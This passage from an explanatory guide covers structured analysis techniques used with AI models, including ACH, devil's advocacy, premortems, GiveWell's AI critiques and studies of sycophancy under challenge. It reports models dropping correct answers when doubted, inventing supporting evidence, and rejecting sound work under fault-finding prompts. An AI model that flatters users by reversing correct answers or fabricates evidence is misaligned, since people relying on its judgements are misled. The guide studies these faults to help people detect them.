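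Simple arithmetic helped more than the method did. Dividing each analyst's four probabilities by their total, so that they added up to 100%, cut the average error across all 50 analysts from 23 points to 13. With a similar correction, the difference between the two groups nearly disappeared. Averaging the corrected estimates of several analysts reduced the error further, with most of the gain coming from the first three people. Averaging reduced the error of random numbers by about as much, so a smaller error doesn't prove that a group is wise. But averaging also improved the analysts' ranking of the tribes, which it didn't do for random numbers.

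Other results are little more encouraging. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) re-examines the same experiment, looking at how the 50 analysts used their information. Those using ACH were less likely to take account of the tribes' shares of the population, which are the starting odds in this problem. Martha Whitesmith's separate 2019 study found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence. In a 2008 experiment by Paul Lehner and others, which Mandel and colleagues describe, ACH reduced confirmation bias in people who weren't analysts but not in analysts.

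People may also fail to apply the method properly, as participants who were supposed to use ACH apparently did in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021). There was also no bias towards guilt for ACH to correct, because participants with and without it favoured questions that might clear the suspect.

The favourable evidence is older. In 2000 Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, compared structured methods with less formal ones and found that the structured methods had significant advantages, according to the Federation of American Scientists. RAND later piloted a way of evaluating the techniques through interviews with analysts and a review of finished intelligence reports, but reached no firm conclusion about the techniques' value.

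Defenders of ACH can object that real intelligence problems don't come with exact percentages and a complete list of explanations. Mandel and colleagues reply that they see no reason why a method that fails on a tidy problem should succeed on a messy one. That is a fair answer about weighing evidence, but it doesn't cover the first step, listing the possible explanations, because the analysts were given all four tribes. The experiment therefore can't show whether ACH corrects the main fault in the clinic's brief, which is that it considers only one explanation.

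Defenders also say that accuracy is only part of the purpose. In their textbook on structured techniques, Heuer and Randolph Pherson describe structured analysis as a way to set out private thinking so that others can share, build on and criticise it. A receptionist who sees "changed recording: 0.8" in the table can point out that the new rule applied only to online bookings. She would have much more trouble finding the same mistake in a fluent paragraph. The table serves this purpose about equally well whether a person or a model filled it in. But if a model did, its stated reasons may not be how it reached the brief, so the receptionist should treat them as new claims to check.

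### Letting a model fill in the matrix

ACH takes time, so it is tempting to hand the work to a model. Roberts (2025), in *LLM SATs FTW*, a conference talk on structured analytic techniques (SATs), describes a tool that does this. Scott Roberts, who teaches cybersecurity at Utah State University, complains that the techniques are hard to learn, work best in teams and take too long.

The user gives the tool a question. The first call to the model produces a list of explanations. A second set of calls produces evidence for and against each one, and a third set scores the explanations against the evidence. The tool exports the scores as a spreadsheet for a person to review. Roberts tried it on the question of who was behind the XZ backdoor, malicious code hidden in widely used compression software.

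According to a web summary of his companion blog post, also called *LLM SATs FTW*, the scores run from −5 to +5 and the tool totals them for each explanation. The analyst then adds evidence, changes scores and makes the final decision. Roberts considers this review essential, according to the summary. He also concludes in his slides that language models don't replace analysts. This is one practitioner's experience, and he gives no figures on how often the tool's rankings were right or how much reviewers had to change.

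The tool also departs from Heuer's method by counting positive scores and by asking for evidence one explanation at a time. Suppose a similar tool listed evidence separately for each of the clinic's explanations. The reminders might have six facts at +3 each and the fall among patients without a mobile at −5, for a total of +13. Changed recording might have only two facts, at +3 and +4, for a total of +7. The reminders would score higher because the model listed more evidence for them, even if all six facts fit changed recording equally well.

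The evidence is a further problem. If the model writes it from memory, some of it may be fabricated, and the scoring calls will treat an invented fact like any other. The clinic can avoid both difficulties by copying each item from its own records and sending it to the model in a separate call, together with all the explanations. For example:

> Here are three possible explanations for a fall in missed appointments, and one item from the clinic's records. For each explanation, suppose it is true. How likely would we be to see this item? Give a probability from 0 to 1 and a reason in one sentence. If the answer depends on something you don't know, say what it is. Don't say which explanation you prefer.

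This prompt is an inference from the faults described above and has not been tested experimentally. It has the model give a probability because "consistent" is ambiguous. Mandel and colleagues note that analysts could read it as how likely the evidence is under the explanation, how likely the explanation is given the evidence, or only how similar the two are. The prompt also leaves out which explanation the brief favoured, because suggesting an answer reduced several models' accuracy in Xiao and Yu's tests. The manager can do the multiplication in a spreadsheet after merging rows that repeat the same fact.

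### Models with a library of techniques

The best evidence on models comes from Zhong and colleagues, who ran each of the 15 models in their July 2026 hypothesis benchmark twice. In one run, the model answered directly. In the other, it could choose from a library of 12 structured techniques, including ACH, brainstorming and building a chronology, and use the results of each in the next. The researchers rated both sets of answers using another model's verdicts.

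The techniques raised the ratings of nine models and lowered those of six, and the average effect across all 15 was almost exactly zero. Kimi K2.5 gained 88 points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost nearly 60. For comparison, more than 360 points separated the best and worst models when they answered directly. The effect did not depend much on how good the model was to begin with.

The published ratings show a clearer pattern when split by type of case. In financial analysis, computer failures and accident investigations, where models could offer several explanations, the techniques raised the average rating by about 25 points, and 11 of the 15 models improved. In the three scientific fields, where models had to offer a single hypothesis, the techniques lowered the average by about 25 points, and 12 models did worse. Opus 4.6 lost about 100 points on the scientific cases and 15 on the others.

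The two groups of cases differ in much more than the number of answers, so the reason isn't certain. One possibility is what Zhong and colleagues call candidate compression. When they read some of the models' work, they noticed that a model would identify several plausible explanations and then drop most of them from its final answer. A demand for a single hypothesis would make this worse. The clinic can guard against it by saving the first list of explanations and checking that each one either appears in the final table or has a stated reason for its removal.

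The pattern suggests that structured techniques suit a question like the clinic's, where the manager wants several explanations. But the benchmark can't show what ACH contributes, because the models chose among 12 techniques. Its ratings also measure how good the explanations looked to another model, not whether they were true. Human experts' rankings did agree closely with that model's overall.

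### When the true explanation is missing

Suppose the real cause is none of the three. In March the clinic also began keeping more appointments free for patients who call the same morning, and people rarely forget an appointment they made two hours ago. If nobody lists this explanation, careful scoring will not reveal it, as Heuer points out in his chapter. The table will still give changed recording 53%, because the percentages of the listed explanations always add up to 100%.

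Low original probabilities can suggest that an explanation is missing. If they had been 0.01, 0.08 and 0.06 instead of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.6, the final percentages would be the same, but the fact would be surprising under every explanation, which is a good reason to look for another. This check fails when a wrong explanation happens to fit well. A new recording rule and more same-day appointments would both lower the rate among patients without a mobile, so the 0.8 would not look suspicious.

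The manager can also add a column for "something else". If all four explanations start out equally likely, and the fall among patients without a mobile has a probability of 0.5 under "something else", the result is 5% for the reminders, 40% for changed recording, 30% for removed patients and 25% for something else. The 0.5 is little more than a guess, since nobody can say how well an unknown explanation fits. But the column is a reminder that the list may be incomplete. Without it, changed recording would pass 50% just because nobody had thought of a fourth explanation.

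This problem is harder to notice when the same model generates the explanations and scores them. If the model is biased toward the view that reminders work, it may leave out a rival explanation in the first call and then score the reminders too generously in later ones. Separate calls don't make the scores independent, because the same model is likely to repeat its mistakes (correlated errors). People who know what happened at the clinic in March are the most likely to supply a missing explanation. The manager should ask the receptionists for their explanations before showing them the model's list, or they may only comment on what is already there.

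Pareschi (2026) accepts the same limit in *Analytic Abduction*, a theoretical paper on explanation by teams of people and AI systems. In the proposed system, a language model suggests candidate explanations from a catalogue of possible causes, and no explanation can go beyond what the catalogue and the model supply. The system allows causes to act together, whereas the clinic's percentages assume only one explanation is true. But the receptionists may have changed the rule in the same month that the clinic removed some patients.

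Pareschi also wants such a system to be able to stop without choosing an explanation. It would commit to one only above a threshold that people set according to how serious an error would be. Below that threshold, it would list the remaining explanations, how they compete and what evidence would decide between them. With changed recording at 53% and removed patients at 40%, the clinic's brief could say that the reminders probably didn't cause the fall, that the cause is still unresolved, and that someone should recount a sample of appointments from before and after March using one definition of "missed".

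## Red-team questioning: assumptions, opposing cases and imagined failure

A careful ACH table doesn't help if nobody at the clinic thinks to list the same-morning appointments. Red-team questioning means questioning an analysis as an opponent or sceptic would, partly to find what the author left out. In a key assumptions check, reviewers ask what a conclusion depends on. In devil's advocacy, they argue for the opposite conclusion, and in a premortem, they suppose that the decision has already gone wrong.

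### The key assumptions check

The reviewer takes one claim and lists the assumptions it depends on, including any the author never wrote down. For each assumption, the reviewer asks how anyone knows it is true and what happens to the claim if it is false, then records the evidence and the name of someone who can check it. The aim is to expose hidden assumptions, like the false premises MacEachin found behind failed forecasts.

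For the claim that reminders caused the fall in missed appointments, the manager could ask:

- What must be true about how staff counted? They must have used one definition of "missed" before and after March. Only the receptionists can confirm this.
- What must be true about who was counted? The clinic must not have removed many patients who often missed appointments. The register would show this.
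- What must be true about the texts? They must have reached enough patients to produce the fall.

Simple arithmetic can settle much of the third question. Suppose the phone company's log shows that texts arrived for only 300 of the 1,000 monthly appointments. At the old rate of 12%, patients would have missed 36 of those 300. Even if the reminders had prevented every one, the monthly total would have fallen only from 120 to 84. The brief reports 80, so the reminders can't explain the whole fall.

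The check often fails because the assumptions it produces apply to any report, such as "the data are accurate". The manager can keep only those that would change the decision if they were false. A model may also answer its own questions. If asked how anyone knows that staff counted consistently, it might invent a clinic policy that required them to. It is safer to have the model write the list and to get the answers from people and records.

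Writing an assumption down also doesn't protect anyone from it. *IACDM* (Moreira, 2026) describes a method for designing software with AI in which each project records its premises before anyone writes code. Four times in 12 trial projects, the program broke a recorded commitment. One design assumed that the program would do one thing at a time, but its software framework did several at once. All four faults were found by luck, for example through a test of something else. Moreira concludes that "a premise is protected only when a test exists that would measure it failing." For the clinic, the recount of appointments from before and after March would be such a test.

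### Devil's advocacy

A devil's advocate takes a conclusion and the evidence behind it, and argues for the opposite as strongly as the evidence allows. The manager reads this opposing brief beside the original. The exercise is meant to expose neglected alternatives and inferences that don't follow. The devil's advocate doesn't weigh the two sides, so the manager still has to do that.

The model needs a definite position to argue. For example:

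> Argue that the clinic should not pay for another year of reminders. Use only the clinic's records, and quote the entry that supports each point. Which fact would the brief's author find hardest to explain? Which statements in the brief does your case not refute?

The opposing case should be that a new recording rule or a shorter patient list could have produced the same 8% fall without any texts. An equal fall among patients with no mobile number would be the hardest fact to explain if the texts were the cause. The last question should establish what is not in dispute, which is that the texts began in March and that the recorded rate fell. This keeps the model from attacking everything, so the manager can see which parts of the brief to keep.

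The main weakness of opposing cases is that a capable model can write a respectable one against almost anything, including a sound conclusion, so having one doesn't show that the conclusion is wrong. The manager has to look at the facts in it and ignore how persuasive it sounds.

Most of the evidence on people comes from experiments with small groups. In 1986 David Schweiger and colleagues found that groups using devil's advocacy made better recommendations than groups that simply sought consensus, although the consensus groups were more satisfied. Sincere disagreement seems to work better than devil's advocacy. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared a dissenter whom the group took to be sincere with several kinds of assigned advocate, varying what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. The sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions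 than any of the assigned advocates. In 2002 Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey found that real differences of opinion also did more than an assigned advocate to reduce groups' preference for reading information that supported their existing view.

One likely reason is that listeners can dismiss an assigned advocate's arguments as part of the job. A model told to argue against a brief is always an assigned advocate, and its readers know that. If a receptionist really doubts that the reminders had any effect, the manager should hear from her before asking a model to argue the opposing case.

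A model may still help people who already disagree. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a model played devil's advocate in group discussions, and one junior participant felt less alone in holding a different opinion. But participants described its effect on decisions as subtle, and some doubted that it was worth the mental effort. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 138 groups of three chose a job candidate after each member received some private information. When a model sent messages to the whole group, members shared more of what they knew about the best candidate. That model also summarised the discussion and encouraged quiet members to speak, so it is unclear how much devil's advocacy contributed.

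### The challenge role that the CIA never set up

The US intelligence agencies once tried to make devil's advocacy permanent. On 4 October 1973 they reported that a major war between Israel and its Arab neighbours was unlikely in the immediate future, but one began two days later. William Colby, who had become Director of Central Intelligence a month earlier, wrote to Henry Kissinger that the agencies had failed in their analysis. He wanted to build "an automatic challenge" into their work.

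By December his staff had proposed a challenge mechanism, predicting in a note that everyone would want one but would quarrel over the details. In January 1974 General Daniel Graham, one of Colby's deputies, had a member of his staff play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. Graham thought the idea deserved more trials, and suggested adding an "artificial" dissent to estimates that passed unanimously year after year.

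The formal study took until November 1974. Its evidence came mainly from interviews with current and former managers of analysis, the people whose work an advocate would challenge. Many said that analysts and their supervisors could handle disagreement better than a separate office could, and some papers had very tight deadlines. Others thought that playing a role would push an advocate towards extreme positions, partly because everyone would know it was an act. One official asked what policymakers were supposed to do with an opposing view that nobody had reason to think correct.

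The study's options ranged from an occasional outside challenger to a new office. According to the study, the options managers found most acceptable were generally the least likely to have a real effect. George Carver, who led the officers responsible for national estimates, argued in a memo called "Devilish Advocacy" that majorities are sometimes wrong, but that it would be rash to assume they always are.

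In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson, who had succeeded Graham, recommended a compromise under which Carver could appoint a senior officer as devil's advocate when a paper was unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to do serious damage if wrong. There is no known record of Colby acting on it. The agencies returned to the idea several times, and the duties of a review panel created in 1977 included devil's advocacy. Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the director, George Tenet, ordered the creation of a "red cell" to think unconventionally, and it existed within days.

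The objections were reasonable, and several apply to a model playing the advocate. But the proposal could disappear without anyone rejecting it, because Wilson's conditions still left someone to decide, case by case, whether to appoint an advocate. The clinic can avoid this with a rule that removes this choice. For example, the rule could say that every AI-written brief recommending a year's spending must come with an opposing case before the manager signs.

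### The premortem

In a premortem, the reviewer assumes that a judgment or plan has turned out badly and explains how it happened. The reviewer starts with the decision, a future date and a statement of the failure, and produces a set of possible causes, each with an early sign to watch for. The exercise is meant to catch overconfidence and omissions, especially conditions that the author forgot because everything was going well.

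The clinic could start with the prompt "It is next March. The clinic renewed the reminders, and missed appointments are back at 12%. What happened?" Answers should include patients learning to ignore the texts and receptionists going back to the old recording rule.

A second question is easier to overlook: "It is next March. The rate stayed at 8%, and the money was still wasted. How?" The answer has to be that the reminders never caused the fall. A manager who watches only the rate would count that year as a success and renew again.

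The third question is "What could we have seen by June, and who would have seen it?" The sign of wasted money would be a rate among patients without mobiles that stays as low as everyone else's, which the receptionists could track.

A premortem produces explanations of how a plan could fail, but it doesn't show how likely each one is. A model can explain the failure of a good plan as fluently as that of a bad one, and the most vivid explanation may be the least likely. Each cause therefore needs a sign that someone can check, because a longer list of worries won't by itself help the manager decide what to do.

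Evidence that premortems help people is weaker than their popularity suggests. In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain imagined events, and found that they gave fuller explanations when they treated the outcome as certain, whether past or future. Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularised the premortem, later wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. But the imagined events had no true causes, so the experiment couldn't show whether anyone's reasons were correct.

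Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010. They gave 178 people a plan for handling a flu epidemic and had them assess it using different methods, including a premortem and a list of pros and cons. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than the other methods. Reducing confidence is useful when people are too confident, but a method that lowered confidence in every plan equally would get the same result.

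Support for using these techniques with models is mostly advice. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (Loweimi, Daneshvar and colleagues, 2026) recommends premortems for tasks that are high-stakes or depend heavily on assumptions, along with steelmanning, which means constructing the strongest form of an opposing position. It offers both as aids to writing prompts and states that such aids are not evidence that a prompt works.

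### GiveWell's AI critics

The most detailed account from practice comes from GiveWell, which researches global health programmes and directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to them. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes tests between May and September 2025 in which AI models critiqued research by GiveWell's own staff. The results therefore show how useful AI critiques can be, but not how faulty AI-written drafts are.

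The first attempts simply gave a model a published report and asked for criticism. The model often repeated concerns that the report already discussed, raised academic points that made no difference to the grant, or exaggerated. GiveWell then developed a process with three stages:

1. ChatGPT's Deep Research feature wrote a 15- to 20-page summary of the academic literature.
2. A model received this summary, GiveWell's report and internal documents. It had to produce 20 to 30 possible critiques, check whether the report already covered each one, estimate its effect on cost-effectiveness and choose the best 15.
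3. GiveWell's researchers decided which critiques deserved further work.

The prompt also listed six areas to consider, including the quality of the evidence, other interpretations and practical obstacles. It included questions meant to produce less obvious concerns, such as what reasons people in the target community would give for why a programme won't work. In a forum post about the project, GiveWell says it reached this design by trial and error and doesn't know which parts help.

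The researchers judged about 15% of the critiques useful. The numbers by area show how few were new to them:

| Area | Critiques | Worth investigating | New to GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | about 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Treatment of acute malnutrition | about 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis screening | about 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria vaccines | about 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Insecticide-treated bed nets | about 15 | 3 | 1 |
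| Seasonal malaria medicine | not given (three separate runs) | 3 | 0 |

In the five areas where critiques were counted, 14 of roughly 85 were worth investigating and six were new. In December 2025, GiveWell's informal impression was that newer models had raised the useful share to around 30%, but it had not repeated the test systematically.

The best finding concerned malnutrition programmes, which weigh children when they arrive, usually at their thinnest, and again when they leave. Some would have gained weight without treatment, so the comparison makes treatment look more effective than it is. GiveWell agreed that this probably inflated its estimate. The clinic's brief would have the same fault if the manager had bought the reminders after an unusually bad month.

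The zero for seasonal medicine is less disappointing than it looks. Another GiveWell team was examining that programme at the same time, and the models' output included concerns about monitoring that the team had found over several weeks of intensive work. GiveWell takes this as a sign that models can find real problems. A reader of the forum post objected that the models might have learned of these concerns from GiveWell's public writing, but GiveWell replied that it had not published them.

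The models were much worse at supporting their critiques. One critique was that free chlorine dispensers might discourage officials from investing in piped water. GiveWell thought this plausible but could find no trace of the focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that the model cited as evidence. Models also claimed, without a sound basis, that a problem could reduce cost-effectiveness by "15-25%", and criticised data that GiveWell doesn't use. They did not help GiveWell identify which critiques were useful.

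The same forum reader also objected that the critique about muddy floodwater weakening chlorine, one of the six new ones, cited no sources. A human critic would have supplied some, the reader argued, and without them a researcher has to do the critic's work before finding out whether the point is valid. GiveWell replied that asking for many citations at the start had produced worse critiques, so its researchers asked for sources afterwards, and only for points that looked credible. Newer models might be able to handle requests for critiques and sources at the same time.

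The process took about 75 minutes of staff time per area, including an hour reading critiques. It produced roughly one new lead per area across the six areas, not counting the time needed to investigate each lead. The reader asked whether researchers would have done better spending that time on the literature. GiveWell hasn't compared the two rigorously, but its impression is that the process was worthwhile for syphilis, which it had studied less, and not for bed nets.

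In *GiveWell’s AI red-teaming limitations aren’t a model problem*, an outside critic argues that the limitations come from asking one model to do everything in a single pass. The critic built a six-stage alternative. GiveWell has since built its own system of several agents, most of which play different critics, and considers it better than its original approach.

Human red teaming at GiveWell has had much larger effects than AI critiques. In 2023 its staff examined their four top charities and found four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work. According to GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, this led to about $37 million in grants that it wouldn't otherwise have made in 2024, and prevented about $20 million in others, out of roughly $340 million. GiveWell doesn't currently expect AI critiques to cause major changes of this kind.

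### When a prompt demands faults

GiveWell's prompt asked for 15 critiques regardless of how many faults the research had, so some of the 85% that GiveWell's researchers rejected may have been generated only to fill the quota.

In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 draft a software project plan, identify exactly three inaccuracies or missed requirements, and revise the draft. The fixed number had a sensible purpose, which was to stop the model from replying with an empty approval. The revised plan beat the draft in all ten trials, but every trial used the same task, and GPT-5 was also the judge. The researchers acknowledge that the model might name three matters of style instead of real problems.

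Asking the model for a fixed number of faults can produce too few or too many. If the clinic's brief has five faults and the prompt asks for exactly three, the model can leave out the worst. If the brief has only one, the model may fill the list with a missing chart label and an awkward sentence, and a busy manager may treat all three as equally serious.

Prompting a model to find fault can lead it to reject sound work. *SoundnessBench* (2026) asks models to judge whether research proposals use sound methods. Under an aggressive prompt, the models rejected an average of 63.8% of the proposals labelled sound. Some of those rejections could be correct, because human reviewers may have missed real flaws. But the rate was still 61.3% for proposals from papers that had earned a conference talk or spotlight, where missed flaws should be rarer. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 approved 77% of 100 sound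 proposals, but only 1% after the researchers had planted severe flaws in them. So at least one model could recognise bad methods, and a harsher tone is not worth using if it leads models to reject most of the good proposals.

A request for harshness can affect a review without being in the prompt, because some AI systems save notes about a user and reread them in later conversations. *The Memory Trap* (2026) gives an example in which Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed a sound business argument. Without a saved note, the model never asserted a flaw in ten attempts, and it praised the argument for rejecting a false choice between keeping customers and finding new ones. With a saved note, it asserted a flaw ten times out of ten. One of these notes came from a student's request for strict grading, and with it the model called the same step a straw man. The example covers one argument and one model, but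 a manager who once asked for blunt feedback should check what the system has saved before trusting its criticism.

Moreira has the opposite worry, that a model told to play a hostile critic may soften its attack because models tend to agree with users. Moreira therefore uses a fixed list of up to 19 review angles, called lenses, each with its own question. The question for the assumptions lens is what a design takes for granted without declaring it. In the 12 trial projects, on average only 11% of a lens's findings also turned up under another. Moreira had expected the assumptions lens to overlap most with the one about separating a program's parts, but the two had no findings in common.

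This is good evidence that different questions produce different criticisms, but it does not show whether the criticisms were right. The projects produced 1,100 findings, more than 90 each, and the model that made them also did the first check for duplicates. Every lens produced at least one unique finding in every project where it applied. That could mean that every design had all those faults, or that a model asked for a certain kind of fault will always supply one.

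More detailed instructions don't reliably solve the problem. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that asking models for explanations and corrections could make them report errors in correct code. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) compared six ways of instructing a critic to review data cleaning. One used a checklist that included checking whether a value already appeared in the table. This check makes sense for finding mistyped entries, but when the task was to fill gaps, where the right answer is missing by definition, it rejected 66.3% of correct entries. A clinic checklist that required every figure to appear in the records would reject a correctly calculated percentage for the same reason.

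*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests rewarding critics for objections that someone can check, and having them state which premise would change the verdict. A prompt for the clinic could apply this while keeping a fixed list of angles:

> Examine the claim that text reminders caused the fall in missed appointments. Consider how staff counted them, which patients they included and what else changed in March. Report a fault only if you can quote the sentence it affects and name the record that would confirm it. Say whether the fault would change the decision to renew. If you find no fault under a heading, write "none found" and list what you checked.

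The list of checks replaces the quota as protection against an empty approval, since a model that finds no faults must still list what it checked. Nobody has tested this exact wording. The manager can try it first on a brief that staff have checked by hand and found to be sound, such as a count of last winter's flu vaccinations. If the model reports three serious faults there too, the prompt is still producing criticism regardless of the brief's quality and needs changing before anyone uses it on the reminders.

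## What a model does when its answer is challenged

A manager who is short of time is more likely to ask a model "Are you sure?" than to list angles for it to check. The model may then correct a mistake, or it may abandon a correct answer, which is an unjustified reversal.

A challenge has four possible outcomes. The model can keep or abandon a right answer, and it can correct or fail to correct a wrong one. Counting only how often the model changes its answer does not distinguish corrections from abandoned right answers.

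### When a challenge helps

Suppose a model has filled in 100 figures for a clinic's annual report and 80 are right. The manager asks "Are you sure?" about each one. The model corrects 30% of the wrong figures, which is 6, and abandons 10% of the right ones, which is 8. The report now has 78 right figures, two fewer than before. The total fell because the model started with four times as many right figures as wrong ones, but was only three times as likely to correct a wrong figure as to abandon a right one.

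In general, let p be the share of answers that were right at first, c the chance that the model corrects a wrong answer, and h the chance that it abandons a right one. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − p)c − ph

The challenge helps when (1 − p)c is greater than ph. Adding pc to both sides gives c > p(c + h), so the condition is:

p < c ÷ (c + h)

Lee (2026) calls this the break-even rule in *Room to Reconsider*. For the annual report, the break-even point is 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 75%, and the model started above that, at 80%. The more accurate a model is, the larger c must be relative to h for a challenge to help. A model that is right 95% of the time gains only if c is more than 19 times h.

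### Two short challenges

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), of the technology services company TELUS Digital, measured all four outcomes in *Certainty robustness*. They gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions from LiveBench, a public benchmark, and challenged each answer with "Are you sure?" and, separately, "You are wrong!". Both challenges started from the same first answer, so the reply to one couldn't affect the reply to the other.

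| Model | Right at first | Right after "Are you sure?" | Right after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 (7 corrected, 2 abandoned) | 166 (11 corrected, 14 abandoned) |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 (6 corrected, 72 abandoned) | 114 (11 corrected, 30 abandoned) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 (10 corrected, 9 abandoned) | 49 (11 corrected, 93 abandoned) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 (12 corrected, 6 abandoned) | 77 (18 corrected, 14 abandoned) |

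GPT-5.2 initially got 133 of 200 answers right, so p is 0.665. When asked "Are you sure?", it corrected 6 of its 67 wrong answers (c ≈ 0.09) and abandoned 72 of its 133 right ones (h ≈ 0.54). The formula gives 0.335 × 0.09 − 0.665 × 0.54, a loss of 33 percentage points in accuracy. At those rates, the question would have helped only a model whose initial answers were right less than about 14% of the time.

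Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by the question but gave up 71% of its right answers when contradicted. GPT-5.2 gave up more right answers after the question than after the contradiction. That is unusual, since *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), which used 11 wordings, reports that more aggressive challenges drew more agreement. A team therefore can't assume that a gently worded challenge is safe for its own model.

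Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy hardly changed. Llama 4 Scout, the least accurate model, became more accurate after both challenges because it had few right answers to lose. After "You are wrong!", it abandoned 19% of its right answers and corrected only 14% of its wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose.

These results come from a company's own preprint, and newer models have since replaced all four that were tested. Each question had one correct answer, unlike most of what a brief contains, and the wording of the challenges was fixed. Saadat and Nemzer don't report whether the models' thinking modes were on, and they had no control in which the model answered again without being challenged. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) points out that models often change a judgement just because someone asks a second time, so the expression of doubt may not have caused all 72 of GPT-5.2's reversals.

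### Newer models

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, included that control. They replayed a question and the model's answer, added one line of pushback and asked for the answer again. In a matching replay, they left out only the pushback. They tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, mostly without visible reasoning.

On short moral dilemmas, how much a model gave way to a user with the opposite opinion had little to do with how much it gave way to a user who only expressed doubt. Across ten models, the two rankings had almost no correlation. An opposing opinion moved GPT-5 mini's verdicts by 38 points more than the control did, while mild doubt moved them by only 5 more. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 3 and 15. Opus 5's verdicts didn't move in either case.

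The dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models arithmetic problems that required tracking two counters through many rounds. When challenged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation. The share of its replies with visible working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91% under four of the six polite wordings, and at least 84% of those replies ended on the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, mostly changed its answer without showing any working, and when faced with an opposing opinion, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. A single flip rate would not distinguish this behavior from Sonnet's corrections.

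*TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 200 problems about the forces in trusses, the triangular frames used in bridges and roofs. Each model first solved the problems itself. It then saw a student's correct solution with a message insisting that the solution was wrong because friends, the professor and the answer key all disagreed.

On problems it had solved, Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct solution only 1.6% of the time, compared with 25.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 50% for GLM-5.3-Flash. A model's ability to solve the problems was a poor predictor of how often it confirmed correct solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the problems, the second-best score, but confirmed only 78% of the correct solutions, while GPT-6 Astra confirmed 96.5% and Opus 5 confirmed 90.5%.

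The work was a student's, and models may treat their own mistakes differently. The researchers also didn't ask a neutral question about correct work, so the models might have rejected some of it without the pressure. Still, the range from 1.6% to 50% is another reason for a team to test its prompts on the model it plans to use.

### Why models give way

The usual explanation is sycophancy learned from human ratings. Developers ask people to compare pairs of answers and train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. If raters prefer an apology to a defence of the original answer, the model learns to apologise. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people often preferred well-written sycophantic responses, and that automated scorers trained on people's choices often gave higher scores to such responses.

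Newer evidence suggests that sycophancy starts before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured it in three small open models after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns from example requests and responses, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons.

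In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that models trained only to predict text already leaned towards an answer suggested in the question. But these models mostly kept their answer when a user objected to it without giving a reason or an alternative. Every version with further training dropped right answers more often after such an objection.

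The two studies don't fully agree, since text-prediction models abandoned right answers more often than fine-tuned ones in Yang and colleagues' tests. The rebuttals in those tests escalated to claims of expertise and citations, which may explain the disagreement. Both studies used models with no more than about 8 billion parameters, so neither can show how the largest commercial models came to do this. But both make it unlikely that ratings are the only cause.

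### Can a model correct itself without outside help?

*Are You Sure?* (Philippe Laban and colleagues, 2023), known as the FlipFlop experiment, was the first large study of how models respond to the question "Are you sure?" It tested ten models on seven classification tasks, using five wordings of the challenge, for a total of 67,640 runs. The models changed their answer 46% of the time on average, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026). Seven of the ten lost at least 10% in accuracy, and the most damaging wording did almost three times as much harm as the least damaging.

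In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, published the same year, Jie Huang and colleagues asked models to review their own reasoning without telling them whether it was right. According to Romanov and Niederer's summary in *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), this did not improve accuracy on school mathematics problems and could lower it.

Models trained to reason at length often stop partway to reconsider a step, but this doesn't guarantee that they can usefully criticise their own work. In *Double-Checker*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked two such models to critique and revise their answers to competition mathematics problems. Accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.7% in the smaller model and from 72.1% to 72.9% in the larger, and the smaller one never produced an informative critique. A model can learn to criticise its work usefully, however. After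 training on 1,730 examples, many of them critiques and revisions, a version of the smaller model reached 66.4%, compared with 57.1% after ordinary training on the same questions without critiques.

Lee found that a model's response to a challenge also depends on how long its reply can be. When Qwen3-4B, a small model, had at most 96 tokens to reply, it corrected 12% of its wrong answers and its accuracy fell slightly. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43%. It also abandoned more right answers, 14% instead of 8%, but its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Earlier tests that allowed only a short reply may have missed many corrections. Lee used only multiple-choice questions and models of up to 8 billion parameters.

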